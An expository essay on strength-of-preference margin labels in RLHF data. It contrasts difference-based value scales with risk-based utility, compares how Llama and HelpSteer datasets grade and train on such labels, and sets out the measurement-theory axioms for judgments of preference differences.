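# Strength-of-preference labels and risk-based utility in preference data

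## What is the difference between "how much better" and "what would you gamble for it"?

Preference data are records of human judgments about what AI systems produce. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses from a language model, then marks the better one. Developers use these records in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some datasets also include margin labels, which record how much better the preferred response is, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to drop the margin labels before training and keep only which response was preferred, though some developers have used them.

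A margin label looks like a quantity, or at least a rough one. Decision theory, which studies how an agent's preferences and beliefs should fit together, has two scales it might be measured on. One comes from asking people how large an improvement is, and the other from asking what risks they would take to get it. The two scales are easy to confuse, but they can give different numbers.

For example, someone asks a chatbot a medical question. Answer A is full and correct, B is vague but safe, and C is wrong and would harm a patient who followed it. A rater prefers A to B and B to C. How good is B compared with A and C?

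### Order and distance

The ranking leaves almost entirely open how much better one option is than another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the standard vocabulary for explaining why in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing anything they represent. An ordinal scale, such as the scale of mineral hardness, represents only order, so any increasing function of the numbers will serve just as well. An interval scale also represents the sizes of the gaps, so one may only move the zero and change the unit, replacing x with ax + b for some positive a.

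Temperature is a familiar example. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade is twice a rise from 20 to 25. In Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees, so the ratio is still two. The ratio of the temperatures themselves depends on the scale (20 is twice 10, but 68 is not twice 50), so it is wrong to call a day at 20 degrees Centigrade twice as hot as a day at 10.

Averages need an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin flips, one between prizes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. But if the numbers only rank the prizes, the top prize could just as well be numbered 10, which changes the averages to 3 and 5 and makes the second flip look better. Stevens did not want to ban averaging ordinal numbers, since it often gives useful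 results, but he warned that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps between successive numbers are unequal.

If we score medical answer C at 0 and A at 1, any score in between for B preserves the ranking. A coin flip between A and C has an average score of 0.5, so whether it is better than B depends on B's exact score, which the ranking does not determine.

### Value: asking about the gaps

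The direct way to get the number is to ask about gaps. A difference comparison is a judgment that the improvement from b to a is at least as large as the improvement from d to c. If a person's difference comparisons are coherent enough, a value function v represents them. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, a paper built around an argument the two of them had, define it by two conditions:

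- v(x) ≥ v(y) exactly when the person finds x at least as good as y;
- v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(c) − v(d) exactly when the person finds the improvement from b to a at least as large as the improvement from d to c.

They borrow the example of a new doctor weighing job offers in five cities. She scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. By these scores, moving from Ann Arbor to Boston (60 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points). Squaring every score keeps the cities in the same order but makes the first move worth 3,600 and the second 6,400, which reverses the comparison. An ordinal scale allows squaring because it records only order. Her scores must also preserve comparisons between differences, and only a change of zero or unit preserves all of them, so v is an interval scale.

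Suppose the medical rater judges the improvement from C to B to be one and a half times the improvement from B to A. With v(C) = 0 and v(A) = 1, this gives v(B) = 0.6. A single comparison of the two improvements would show only that the first is larger, and hence that v(B) is above 0.5. To arrive at 0.6, the rater needs other answers to compare against, such as a series that goes from C to A in five equal steps of improvement, with B at the end of the third step.

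No probabilities have come into it. The rater has compared answers that a patient would receive for certain.

### Utility: asking about gambles

The other method uses a lottery question, in which someone chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. In the medical example, the rater chooses between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The rater takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and takes B if p is close to 0. At some value in between, the rater is indifferent, and for this rater that value is p = 0.8.

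Call the new scale u, the risk utility, and again set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. If the worth of a gamble is the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities, then indifference fixes the remaining number:

u(B) = 0.8 × u(A) + 0.2 × u(C) = 0.8.

In general, a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the expected utility

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … = Σ pₖu(Oₖ).

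Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason to value gambles by this average, starting from a person's choices rather than from the formula. They proved that a person's preferences over lotteries fit the formula, for some u, exactly when they meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them (independence).

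The last two conditions, continuity and independence, are open to dispute. A rater violates continuity if they would not accept even a tiny chance of the harmful answer C to get something better than B. The usual reply is that people who say they would accept no risk of death for a gain will still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence and see nothing irrational in doing so.

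When the conditions hold, the theorem determines u except for its zero and unit. If we set C to 1 and A to 5, B must be 4.2. Risk utility is therefore also an interval scale.

### Where the two scales part

Both scales are interval scales that rank the answers A, B, C and have the same end points. They differ only in the value they give B, which is 0.6 on one and 0.8 on the other, but that difference is enough to change what an agent should do.

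Consider a chatbot that does not reliably know the answer. If it attempts a full reply, the reply comes out as A with some probability and as C otherwise. It can also play safe and give B. With end points at 0 and 1, the average score of an attempt is simply the chance of A, and the comparison with B looks like this:

| Chance that an attempt gives A (otherwise C) | Option with the higher average v (B scores 0.6) | Option with the higher average u (B scores 0.8) |
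|---|---|---|
| 50% | B | B |
| 70% | Attempt | B |
| 90% | Attempt | Attempt |

Between 60% and 80%, the two scales favor opposite choices. In the middle row, an agent that maximizes average v sends out the harmful answer 30% of the time, in situations where the rater would always have chosen the vague one. The agent accepts a risk of harm of up to 40%, twice the rater's limit.

The rater has not made a mistake, because someone can judge B to be a little over halfway from C to A and still want very favorable odds before giving up B for a gamble that might end in harm. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1982) describes choices between risky options as depending on both strength of preference and attitude to risk. It measures the second, which it calls the relative risk attitude, by comparing u with v.

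It is tempting all the same to read strengths of preference straight off u. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, set out the argument that led many economists to do so after the Second World War. Take one coin flip between w and z and another between y and x. If someone prefers the first, then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

and rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). That looks just like the statement that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. The algebra is fine. But the premise was a choice between gambles, and whatever the person feels about gambling has gone into u along with everything else. In the medical example the gap in u from C to B is four times the gap from B to A. The rater, asked directly, put it at one and a half times.

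Although u is an interval scale, its gaps measure strength of preference only under a further assumption about how the person's choices among gambles relate to their judgments of difference. Baccelli and Mongin call such a scale "relatively cardinal" because its gaps are determinate only if we have already decided to represent choices by expected values. In the medical example, we could square the expected utility of every lottery and get exactly the same ranking of lotteries.

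### What a reward model learns

All this bears on RLHF because of how developers use the comparisons. They first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r. The standard recipe, as Lambert sets it out, relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring response i to response j is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

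P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so only the differences between rewards matter. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. In the second stage, developers train the language model to raise the expected reward, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. The model is called a policy in this role because it assigns a probability to each possible response.

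Expected reward, like expected utility, is a sum of values weighted by their probabilities. A policy that answers the medical question with A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time is a lottery, and training scores it as one, so the reward serves as a risk utility. Lambert observes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives designers a theoretical justification for such functions, then lists reasons to doubt that human preferences meet its conditions. A simpler concern is that raters in the standard recipe are not asked any questions about lotteries.

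Annotators who only choose between two responses don't report how much better one is than the other. Bradley–Terry rewards come from how often people choose one response over another, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a response that corrects an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so the model assigns both improvements about the same difference in reward.

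They also prove that no training algorithm that uses only bare comparisons is guaranteed to find the best available model for every possible preference, because the same record of wins fits many different preferences. Suppose one model removes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and its rival has nicer wording on two others. The rival wins two comparisons out of three. If the medical fix is worth 100 and each wording improvement is worth 0.2, the first model is far better, but the win counts don't show this.

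Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters what they would pay for each improvement, fitting rewards to those prices, and maximising the average reward. They collected over 25,000 such judgments. On held-out examples, rewards trained on prices predicted the stated prices with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on wins alone. A model trained on prices should be better at predicting them, but the size of the gap suggests that the Bradley–Terry rewards missed a good deal about how much raters valued each improvement.

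The last step of the remedy uses prices for guaranteed improvements to measure risk utility, which is needed to rank models correctly because the framework treats each model as a set of lotteries over responses. This relies on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that utility is quasi-linear in money, so every extra dollar adds the same amount. For a risk utility, this means that the rater is neutral towards gambles over money, and a price is then a difference in u by assumption. Without the assumption, the step can fail. A rater might pay $6 to replace C with B and $4 to replace B with A, which puts B at 0.6 on a scale from C at 0 to A at 1, and still refuse to exchange B for any gamble between A and C with less than an 80% chance of A.

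It is easy to take the same step with margin labels, which use words in place of prices. The step is sound only if the labels measure differences, and they may not. A rater who picks "significantly better" may mean that the improvement is large, or only that they are sure there is one. Some theorists doubt that the size of an improvement is even a clear notion. The economist Mark Machina, whom Smith and Dyer quote, wrote that he would respond to a question about it "by asking what it meant". Even if the labels do measure differences, the step also requires that those differences determine which risks to take.

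## What do "significantly better" labels record, and how does training use them?

Some margin labels mix the size of an improvement with the annotator's confidence in it. Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) describes one such scheme. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and had to choose one. They then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last grade covers pairs of nearly equal quality as well as pairs the annotator could not judge.

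Meta found that annotators agreed with one another more often on pairs with higher grades. Its helpfulness reward model also predicted their choices better on those pairs. It was right on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. This pattern is expected under both readings of the labels, since a large difference is usually easy to see. Over 14 weekly batches, the lowest grade became much more common and the highest became less common. Meta attributes this to its models improving, so that annotators more often faced two good answers.

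For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) again reports four grades, with "marginally better" at the bottom. Meta used the grades as a filter, keeping pairs in the top two and discarding the others as too similar. It treated the two remaining grades alike in training.

### What the instructions ask for

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, published the rules they gave annotators. Their scale runs from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). It has no zero, though annotators could reject both responses as invalid. The three strengths mean roughly this:

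- **Slightly better (1):** the difference is minor or a matter of taste, and neither response is more correct or follows the instructions better.
- **Better (2):** one response is clearly better, but the other is usually still appropriate.
- **Much better (3):** one response is correct and the other is not, or only one follows the instructions, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting.

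Under these rules, the rating depends largely on the kind of fault. A correct response is rated 3 points better than a quiz answer with a wrong date, and also 3 points better than a medical answer with a wrong dose, although few people would call the two improvements equal. Annotators who see no difference in quality must still choose one response and are instructed to prefer the shorter, so a 1 can record no perceived difference in quality.

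Three to five people graded each pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three closest grades, averaged them and rounded the result. A published grade of 2 may come from three annotators who each chose 2, or from two who chose 1 and one who chose 3. About 22% of pairs averaged to zero, 33% were labeled slightly better, and the remaining 45% fell in the two stronger grades.

Agreement on the raw grades was only moderate, at 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements most. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after the team dropped outlying grades and the 10% of pairs whose three closest grades still spanned more than two points, and to 0.878 without the zeros. Because the team selected the data behind the two higher figures for agreement, 0.489 is the better guide to how well people agree on a grade.

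Annotators also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two ratings correlated with the preference label at 0.90. This suggests that the labels behave like differences in helpfulness. But annotators compared the responses straight after rating them, so anyone trying to be consistent would have produced much of that correlation. And when two responses had equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

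*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scale to 40,476 samples and reached a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. The grades cluster around −2 and 2 in the general, science and coding parts of the dataset, but around zero in the multilingual part, as they do in HelpSteer2-Preference.

The team offers two possible explanations. Scale AI, the contractor for the first three parts, may have trained its annotators to record stronger preferences, or the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. Neither explanation is enough by itself, because Scale AI also annotated HelpSteer2-Preference and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. If a contractor's training can turn a 1 into a 2, the same grade can represent different strengths of preference in different datasets.

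### Three ways to use a grade

Training minimizes a number called the loss. The standard loss for a pair of responses is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. This loss does not depend on the grade. Developers have changed it in three main ways.

**A margin term** goes inside the logistic function:

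loss = −log σ(Δ − m).

Meta used this for Llama 2 and tried two sets of margins. From the highest grade to the lowest, the margins were 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 in one set, and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the other. A margin can also be the difference between two separate ratings. In Lambert's example, the preferred response is rated 5 and the other is rated 2, so the margin is 3.

**A weight** goes outside:

loss = −w log σ(Δ).

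Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced this version as Scaled Bradley–Terry, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. A weight of 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times in the data.

**A soft label** replaces the verdict with a target probability t that the preferred response wins:

loss = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ).

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) test a method of this kind with t = σ(2.2k) for grade k. This converts the three grades to probabilities of 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%, so the method treats the strength of a preference as confidence in it.

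### What a margin does to the fitted gap

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses, and one response wins 70% of the time. Every verdict carries the same margin m, which applies to whichever response wins. If d is the reward of the usual winner minus the reward of the other, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(d − m) − 0.3 log σ(−d − m).

It is lowest where 0.7 σ(m − d) = 0.3 σ(m + d). With no margin, this gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is the gap at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 70% win rate. The same calculation for other margins and win rates gives:

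| Win rate | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 3.29 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |

The fitted gap mixes the margin that the developer chose with the rate at which annotators agreed. A pair that splits 90 to 10 with a margin of 1 ends up with almost the same gap as a pair that splits 70 to 30 with a margin of 3, so the rewards alone can't distinguish the two. For a large margin m and a win rate p above one half, the best gap approaches m + ln[(2p − 1)/(1 − p)], so raising the margin raises the gap by almost the same amount. The rewards also no longer predict annotators' choices accurately. The second pair's gap of 3.29 implies a 96% win rate under the Bradley–Terry model, but the annotators split 70 to 30.

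Real datasets rarely contain repeated verdicts of this kind. Khorasani and colleagues counted 6,766 training comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference across 6,765 prompts, so all but one prompt had a single pair of responses. Each pair has one averaged label and no opposing label.

In that case no finite gap is best, because the loss −log σ(Δ − m) keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever the margin. The resulting gap depends on how long training runs and on what the network has learned from other pairs. The margin still changes how strongly training widens the gap at each point. At Δ = 3, the slope of the loss is about 0.05 in magnitude without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 3, so the margin keeps training separating the responses long after they are in the right order. Meta saw a similar effect in Llama 2, where adding margins moved reward scores apart into two clusters, and larger margins did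 so more strongly. The Llama 2 report warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts.

A weight instead acts like extra votes, without specifying how large the gap should be. If every verdict on the 70% pair has the same weight, the weight multiplies the whole expression and the best gap stays at 0.85, but the pair counts for more when the network has to trade it off against others. If the usual winner's victories have weight 3 and its defeats have weight 1, the best gap rises to ln 7, or 1.95, as if it had won 87.5% of the votes.

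Soft labels do specify how far apart the two responses' scores should be. With a target probability of t = σ(2.2k) for grade k, the loss on even a single label is lowest at a finite gap of exactly 2.2k, which is 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6 for the three grades. The equal steps between grades come from the formula, not from the annotators.

### Do the grades help?

Margins help a little. In Meta's test for Llama 2, the helpfulness reward model chose the right response 62.5% of the time without margins, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. Large margins raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on the least distinct pairs. Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the dataset grew.

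Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the standard, margin and weighted losses on the same data. They scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each ask a model to tell a preferred response from a rejected one. They trained each version once from an ordinary language model and once from a reward model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings:

| Loss | From a language model | From a ratings model |
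|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 before any of this training, so only the weighted loss improved on it. The team's explanation is that a margin can penalize a model even for ranking a pair correctly. If a "much better" pair has a gap of 1 in the correct direction, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is only 0.94. If the gap is 3 in the wrong direction, the margin loss is 6.0 and the weighted loss is 9.1. The team also expects weights to reduce the damage from annotation errors, which are more common among slight preferences. This second argument treats the grade as a sign of reliability, and it would hold even if grades were unrelated to how much better one response is.

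The advantage is about one point, and the team used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoints to report. When they used the three losses to train language models directly, the models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, with margins of error of around 3 points. More importantly, RewardBench and Meta's test only check whether the better response gets the higher reward, so a model could pass both even if the gaps between its rewards were the wrong size.

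### Margins in 2026

Khorasani and colleagues' paper, from September 2026, is a recent example of margins in use. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. In place of a reward, DPO uses the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become than under a fixed reference model, multiplied by a constant. By default, grade k gets a margin of k, so the margins are equally spaced. The authors present this as a working choice and say that the labels do not establish equal spacing. (Other methods learn the thresholds between grades from data.)

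They add a learned scale q for each prompt, to account for prompts on which human verdicts are less certain. They test two versions of the loss, one with Δ/q − k inside the logistic function and the other with (Δ − k)/q. In the first, k measures a gap relative to the noise on that prompt, which is close to treating the grade as confidence. In the second, k is an amount of reward, whatever the noise. With a one-billion-parameter model, the two versions beat ordinary DPO in 58.3% and 58.8% of comparisons on one set of prompts, and in 56.9% and 55.9% on another. These results do not support one reading of the grade over the other.

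Margins alone added less. With an eight-billion-parameter model, fixed margins won 54.8% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on the second set of prompts. The paper's best method, which also adjusts for response length, won 65.3%, but only 56.6% with q held at 1. On AlpacaEval, a separate test of instruction following, fixed margins scored 15.7%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 16.4%.

Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether strong grades predict agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference. They set aside one annotator's verdict at a time and looked at cases where the others all preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. The 100% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the dataset's creators had already removed samples whose three closest grades spread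 over more than two points. If two of those grades average 2 or more, a third in the opposite direction would break that limit. Khorasani and colleagues say that the check cannot distinguish a larger gap in reward from a gap that is only larger relative to the noise.

Another check would be whether the labels add up. If the grades measured differences in equal steps, and response a were one grade above b and b one grade above c, then a should be two grades above c. Checking this requires a closed loop of comparisons among responses to the same prompt. Khorasani and colleagues found such a loop for one of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data.

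## When do comparisons of differences add up to a scale?

Differences on a scale always add up, but people's judgments of difference need not. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky worked out when they do in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), a treatise on how numbers can represent qualitative observations. Their "algebraic difference structure" is a list of conditions, or axioms, on a person's difference comparisons. If the comparisons meet all of them, a value function exists. (Franz Alt had proved a theorem of this kind in 1936.)

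### Five axioms

For outcomes a, b, c and d, ab ≿ cd means that the person judges the improvement from b to a to be at least as large as the improvement from d to c. ab ~ cd means that they judge the two to be equal, and ab ≻ cd means that they judge the first to be strictly larger. If b is better than a, then ab is a worsening and ranks below no change, which is written bb. The relation therefore includes ordinary preference, since the person prefers a to b exactly when ab ≻ bb.

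The axioms are:

- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two changes, so ab ≿ cd or cd ≿ ab. The comparisons are also transitive: if ab ≿ cd and cd ≿ ef, then ab ≿ ef.
- **Sign reversal.** If ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba. When a move gains more than another, undoing it loses more.
- **Weak monotonicity.** If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′. When each of two successive improvements is at least as large as its counterpart, so is the total.
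- **Solvability.** If ab ≿ cd ≿ aa, there are outcomes x and y such that ax ~ cd and yb ~ cd. One can mark off a smaller improvement inside a larger one, from either end.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a₂a₁ ~ a₃a₂ ~ a₄a₃ and so on, the steps are not zero, and the whole series lies between two fixed outcomes, then the series is finite.

Weak monotonicity is the main condition for differences to add up to a scale. Any scale v must satisfy it, because adding v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(a′) − v(b′) to v(b) − v(c) ≥ v(b′) − v(c′) cancels the middle terms and leaves v(a) − v(c) ≥ v(a′) − v(c′). The Archimedean condition would fail for a rater who thought that every corrected typo improves an answer by the same amount, but that no number of corrected typos could match correcting a dangerous dose. Wakker (1988) notes in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that solvability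 is the only one of the five conditions that a person can violate while still having a value function.

### Counting equal steps

The theorem is that if the five axioms hold, there is a function v such that ab ≿ cd exactly when v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(c) − v(d), and any other function that does this has the form αv + β, with α positive. This makes v an interval scale.

The proof constructs v by counting steps, each equal to a chosen small improvement. Starting from a poor outcome, we use solvability to find an outcome one step above it, then another one step above that, until we reach a good outcome. The Archimedean condition guarantees that this takes a finite number of steps. The score of any outcome in between is the number of steps below it divided by the total. Weak monotonicity ensures that three steps at the bottom of the series amount to the same improvement as three steps at the top.

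The medical rater's score of 0.6 for B came from such a series, in which B was three steps up out of five. If B had fallen between the third and fourth steps, its score would have been between 0.6 and 0.8. Ten steps of half the size would narrow the range to 0.1, and smaller steps would narrow it further. If no smaller step exists, the outcomes are evenly spaced and the count is exact.

The same series shows that the scale is unique once C is set at 0 and A at 1. Suppose two such scales gave some outcome x values that differ by 0.01. Both scales must assign the same numbers to a series of equal steps from C to A. If the steps are smaller than 0.01, x lies between the same two neighbors on both scales, so its values can't differ by that much.

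All of this depends on the steps being equal. *Representational Measurement Theory* describes how the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner measured sensations by counting "just noticeable differences", increases in a stimulus that people detect with some fixed probability. Fechner assumed, without giving evidence, that these were equal steps of sensation. Bradley–Terry rewards involve a similar assumption about equal win rates.

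### Suppes and Winet's axioms

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, had already derived an interval scale v from difference comparisons, using eleven axioms, several of which correspond to the five above. Their system has two basic relations, one for preference and one for the size of a difference regardless of its direction. The theorem therefore uses absolute values. The difference between x and y is no larger than the difference between z and w exactly when |v(x) − v(y)| ≤ |v(z) − v(w)|.

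Both designs have parallels in preference data. Llama 2's annotators gave a direction and a size separately, while HelpSteer2-Preference combines them in one signed grade, like the signed differences of Krantz and colleagues.

The two systems also differ in how many outcomes they need. Suppes and Winet require a midpoint between any two outcomes. If the person prefers one outcome to another, there must be a third halfway between them, a fourth halfway between the first and the third, and so on without end. The solvability axiom of Krantz and colleagues allows finite sets, but only when neighboring outcomes are all equally far apart, as Gerasimou (2019) points out in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*.

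Suppes and Winet defended midpoints by citing laboratory studies in which people adjusted a tone until it seemed halfway between two others. They also proposed an experiment in which a housewife trades six household appliances, and they acknowledged that six items could not satisfy their axioms, though more items should come closer. Chatbot responses are more like appliances than tones, since nobody can adjust a response until its value is exactly halfway between two others. *Strength of preference and cardinal utility* (Köbberling, 2006) gives simpler and more general conditions, from which the earlier derivations follow as corollaries.

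### Five cities and ten improvements

The young doctor in Smith and Dyer's example scored San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The table ranks the ten possible improvements from one city to another and adds a second set of scores, with Boston at 55, Los Angeles at 45 and Chicago at 5.

| Improvement | Size on the doctor's scores | Size on the second scores |
|---|---|---|
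| Ann Arbor to San Francisco | 100 | 100 |
| Chicago to San Francisco | 85 | 95 |
| Los Angeles to San Francisco; Ann Arbor to Boston | 60 | 55 |
| Chicago to Boston | 45 | 50 |
| Boston to San Francisco; Ann Arbor to Los Angeles | 40 | 45 |
| Chicago to Los Angeles | 25 | 40 |
| Los Angeles to Boston | 20 | 10 |
| Ann Arbor to Chicago | 15 | 5 |

Both sets of scores rank the differences between the five cities in the same order, including ties, so comparing those differences cannot distinguish the two sets. But the move from Boston to San Francisco is 2⅔ times as large as the move from Ann Arbor to Chicago on the doctor's scores, and nine times as large on the second set.

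The uniqueness clause does not apply because the cities violate solvability. The step from Ann Arbor to Chicago is worth 15, so solvability requires a city 15 points below San Francisco, but no city scores 85. With the end points fixed at 0 and 100, the ranking allows any score between 50 and 66⅔ for Boston, between 33⅓ and 50 for Los Angeles, and between 0 and 20 for Chicago.

The scores would be exact if the doctor had judged enough improvements to be equal. Five cities have four gaps between neighboring scores. Fixing the total of the gaps at 100 leaves three unknowns, which take three independent equalities to determine. The table's two ties provide only one, because both mean that the scores for Boston and Los Angeles add up to 100. *Unique finite difference measurement (1988)* studies when equalities among such gaps determine a scale.

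### When no scale fits

Other answers would fit no scale at all. Suppose the doctor keeps the same order of cities but makes these three judgments:

1. Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than Chicago to Los Angeles.
2. Los Angeles to Boston is a bigger improvement than Ann Arbor to Chicago.
3. Ann Arbor to Los Angeles is a bigger improvement than Los Angeles to San Francisco.

The first two judgments compare each half of the trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with the corresponding half of the trip from Ann Arbor to Los Angeles. The trip to San Francisco ranks higher on both halves but lower as a whole, which violates weak monotonicity.

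The same contradiction appears if we write each judgment as an inequality, using initials for the scores:

- S − B > L − C
- B − L > C − A
- L − A > S − L

Adding the left sides gives S − A, and so does adding the right sides, so the three judgments together imply that S − A is greater than itself.

This method works for any finite set of difference comparisons. Each comparison is a linear inequality, or an equation for a tie. A standard computer program can find scores that satisfy all of them or show that none exist. No scores exist exactly when some of the comparisons, perhaps counted more than once, add up to a contradiction like the one above. MACBETH, a method from decision analysis, applies this to verbal grades.

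A contradiction can involve any number of comparisons, so a finite set can satisfy weak order, sign reversal and weak monotonicity and still not fit any scale. Wakker explains that the exact conditions for finite sets form an infinite list, with no straightforward way to test them one by one. The list isn't needed under solvability, which assumes a rich supply of outcomes, because three short axioms and the Archimedean condition are then enough.

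Most preference data cannot produce a contradiction. When each prompt has only one pair of responses, as in nearly all of HelpSteer2-Preference, we could score the worse response 0 and the better one 1, 2 or 3 to match the strength label, and every label would fit. This would be true even if annotators had assigned the labels at random.

### Which axioms could raters' answers test?

According to Narens and Luce (1976), in *The Algebra of Measurement*, the axioms of a measurement theory should be either approximately true laws or plausible conditions, even if nobody can test them. The difference structure has axioms of both kinds.

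Researchers could test weak order by showing a rater two pairs of responses at a time, asking which improvement is larger, and looking for cycles among three such pairs. Ordinary margin labels can't provide this test because sorting pairs by grade always gives a transitive order, even if the rater would contradict that order when comparing the improvements directly.

To test sign reversal, researchers could show the same two responses again in the opposite order. A rater who favours whichever response comes first might grade a as "much better" than b when a comes first, but only "slightly better" when a comes second. Developers using a signed scale will miss this problem if they record only one grade and flip its sign to get the other.

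Testing weak monotonicity requires three responses to each of two prompts, with every pair graded. If a over b gets a higher grade than a′ over b′, and b over c gets a higher grade than b′ over c′, then a over c must not get a lower grade than a′ over c′. The test requires only that a higher grade always means a larger improvement, on both prompts. It does not assume that the grades are equally spaced, as a check that one grade plus one grade makes two would. The HelpSteer3 training data contain only one closed loop, so researchers would need to collect new labels to run this test.

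Solvability and the Archimedean condition are idealizations. A language model can write many answers of intermediate quality, but none is guaranteed to match a given improvement exactly. No finite dataset can contradict the Archimedean condition, because that would require observing an infinite series of answers.

Wakker warns against treating all such conditions as harmless, because several conditions together can rule out observations that each one alone allows. For example, if a finite set of comparisons satisfies the first three axioms but fits no scale, adding imagined outcomes until solvability holds must break another axiom. Otherwise, the theorem would give a scale for the enlarged set, and that scale would also fit the original comparisons.

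### Strength of preference without a scale

Gerasimou argues that the classical theory credits people with too much precision. If a person has an interval scale of value, their preference for a over b is exactly r times as strong as their preference for c over d, for some number r. Gerasimou compares this with the precision of a professional thermometer. Gerasimou adds, drawing on a 1982 observation by Kaushik Basu, that a scale whose values fill a whole interval also implies comparisons between differences of differences, and so on to any order.

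Nobody has to report the ratio, because the theorem derives it from many judgments of "larger" or "smaller", each of which may be easy to make. But the derivation needs many outcomes. With only five cities, the doctor's comparisons do not determine whether a ratio is 2⅔ or nine, so any precise ratio comes from the analyst's choice of scale.

Gerasimou's alternative assigns a number s(a, b) to each pair of outcomes instead of to each outcome. A higher number means a stronger preference. The numbers must satisfy sign reversal and lateral consistency. Lateral consistency means that if the person prefers a to b and b to c, then s(a, c) must be at least as large as both s(a, b) and s(b, c), though it need not equal their sum. Any increasing transformation of s works just as well, so the numbers show only the order of the intensities.

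This model can accommodate the doctor's three contradictory judgments. The intensities can be 7 for Ann Arbor to Los Angeles, 6 for Los Angeles to San Francisco, 4 for Boston to San Francisco, 3 for Chicago to Los Angeles, 2 for Los Angeles to Boston and 1 for Ann Arbor to Chicago. The remaining improvements can be 10 for Ann Arbor to San Francisco, 9 for Chicago to San Francisco, 8 for Ann Arbor to Boston and 5 for Chicago to Boston. All three judgments then hold, and every improvement has a higher intensity than any smaller improvement within it.

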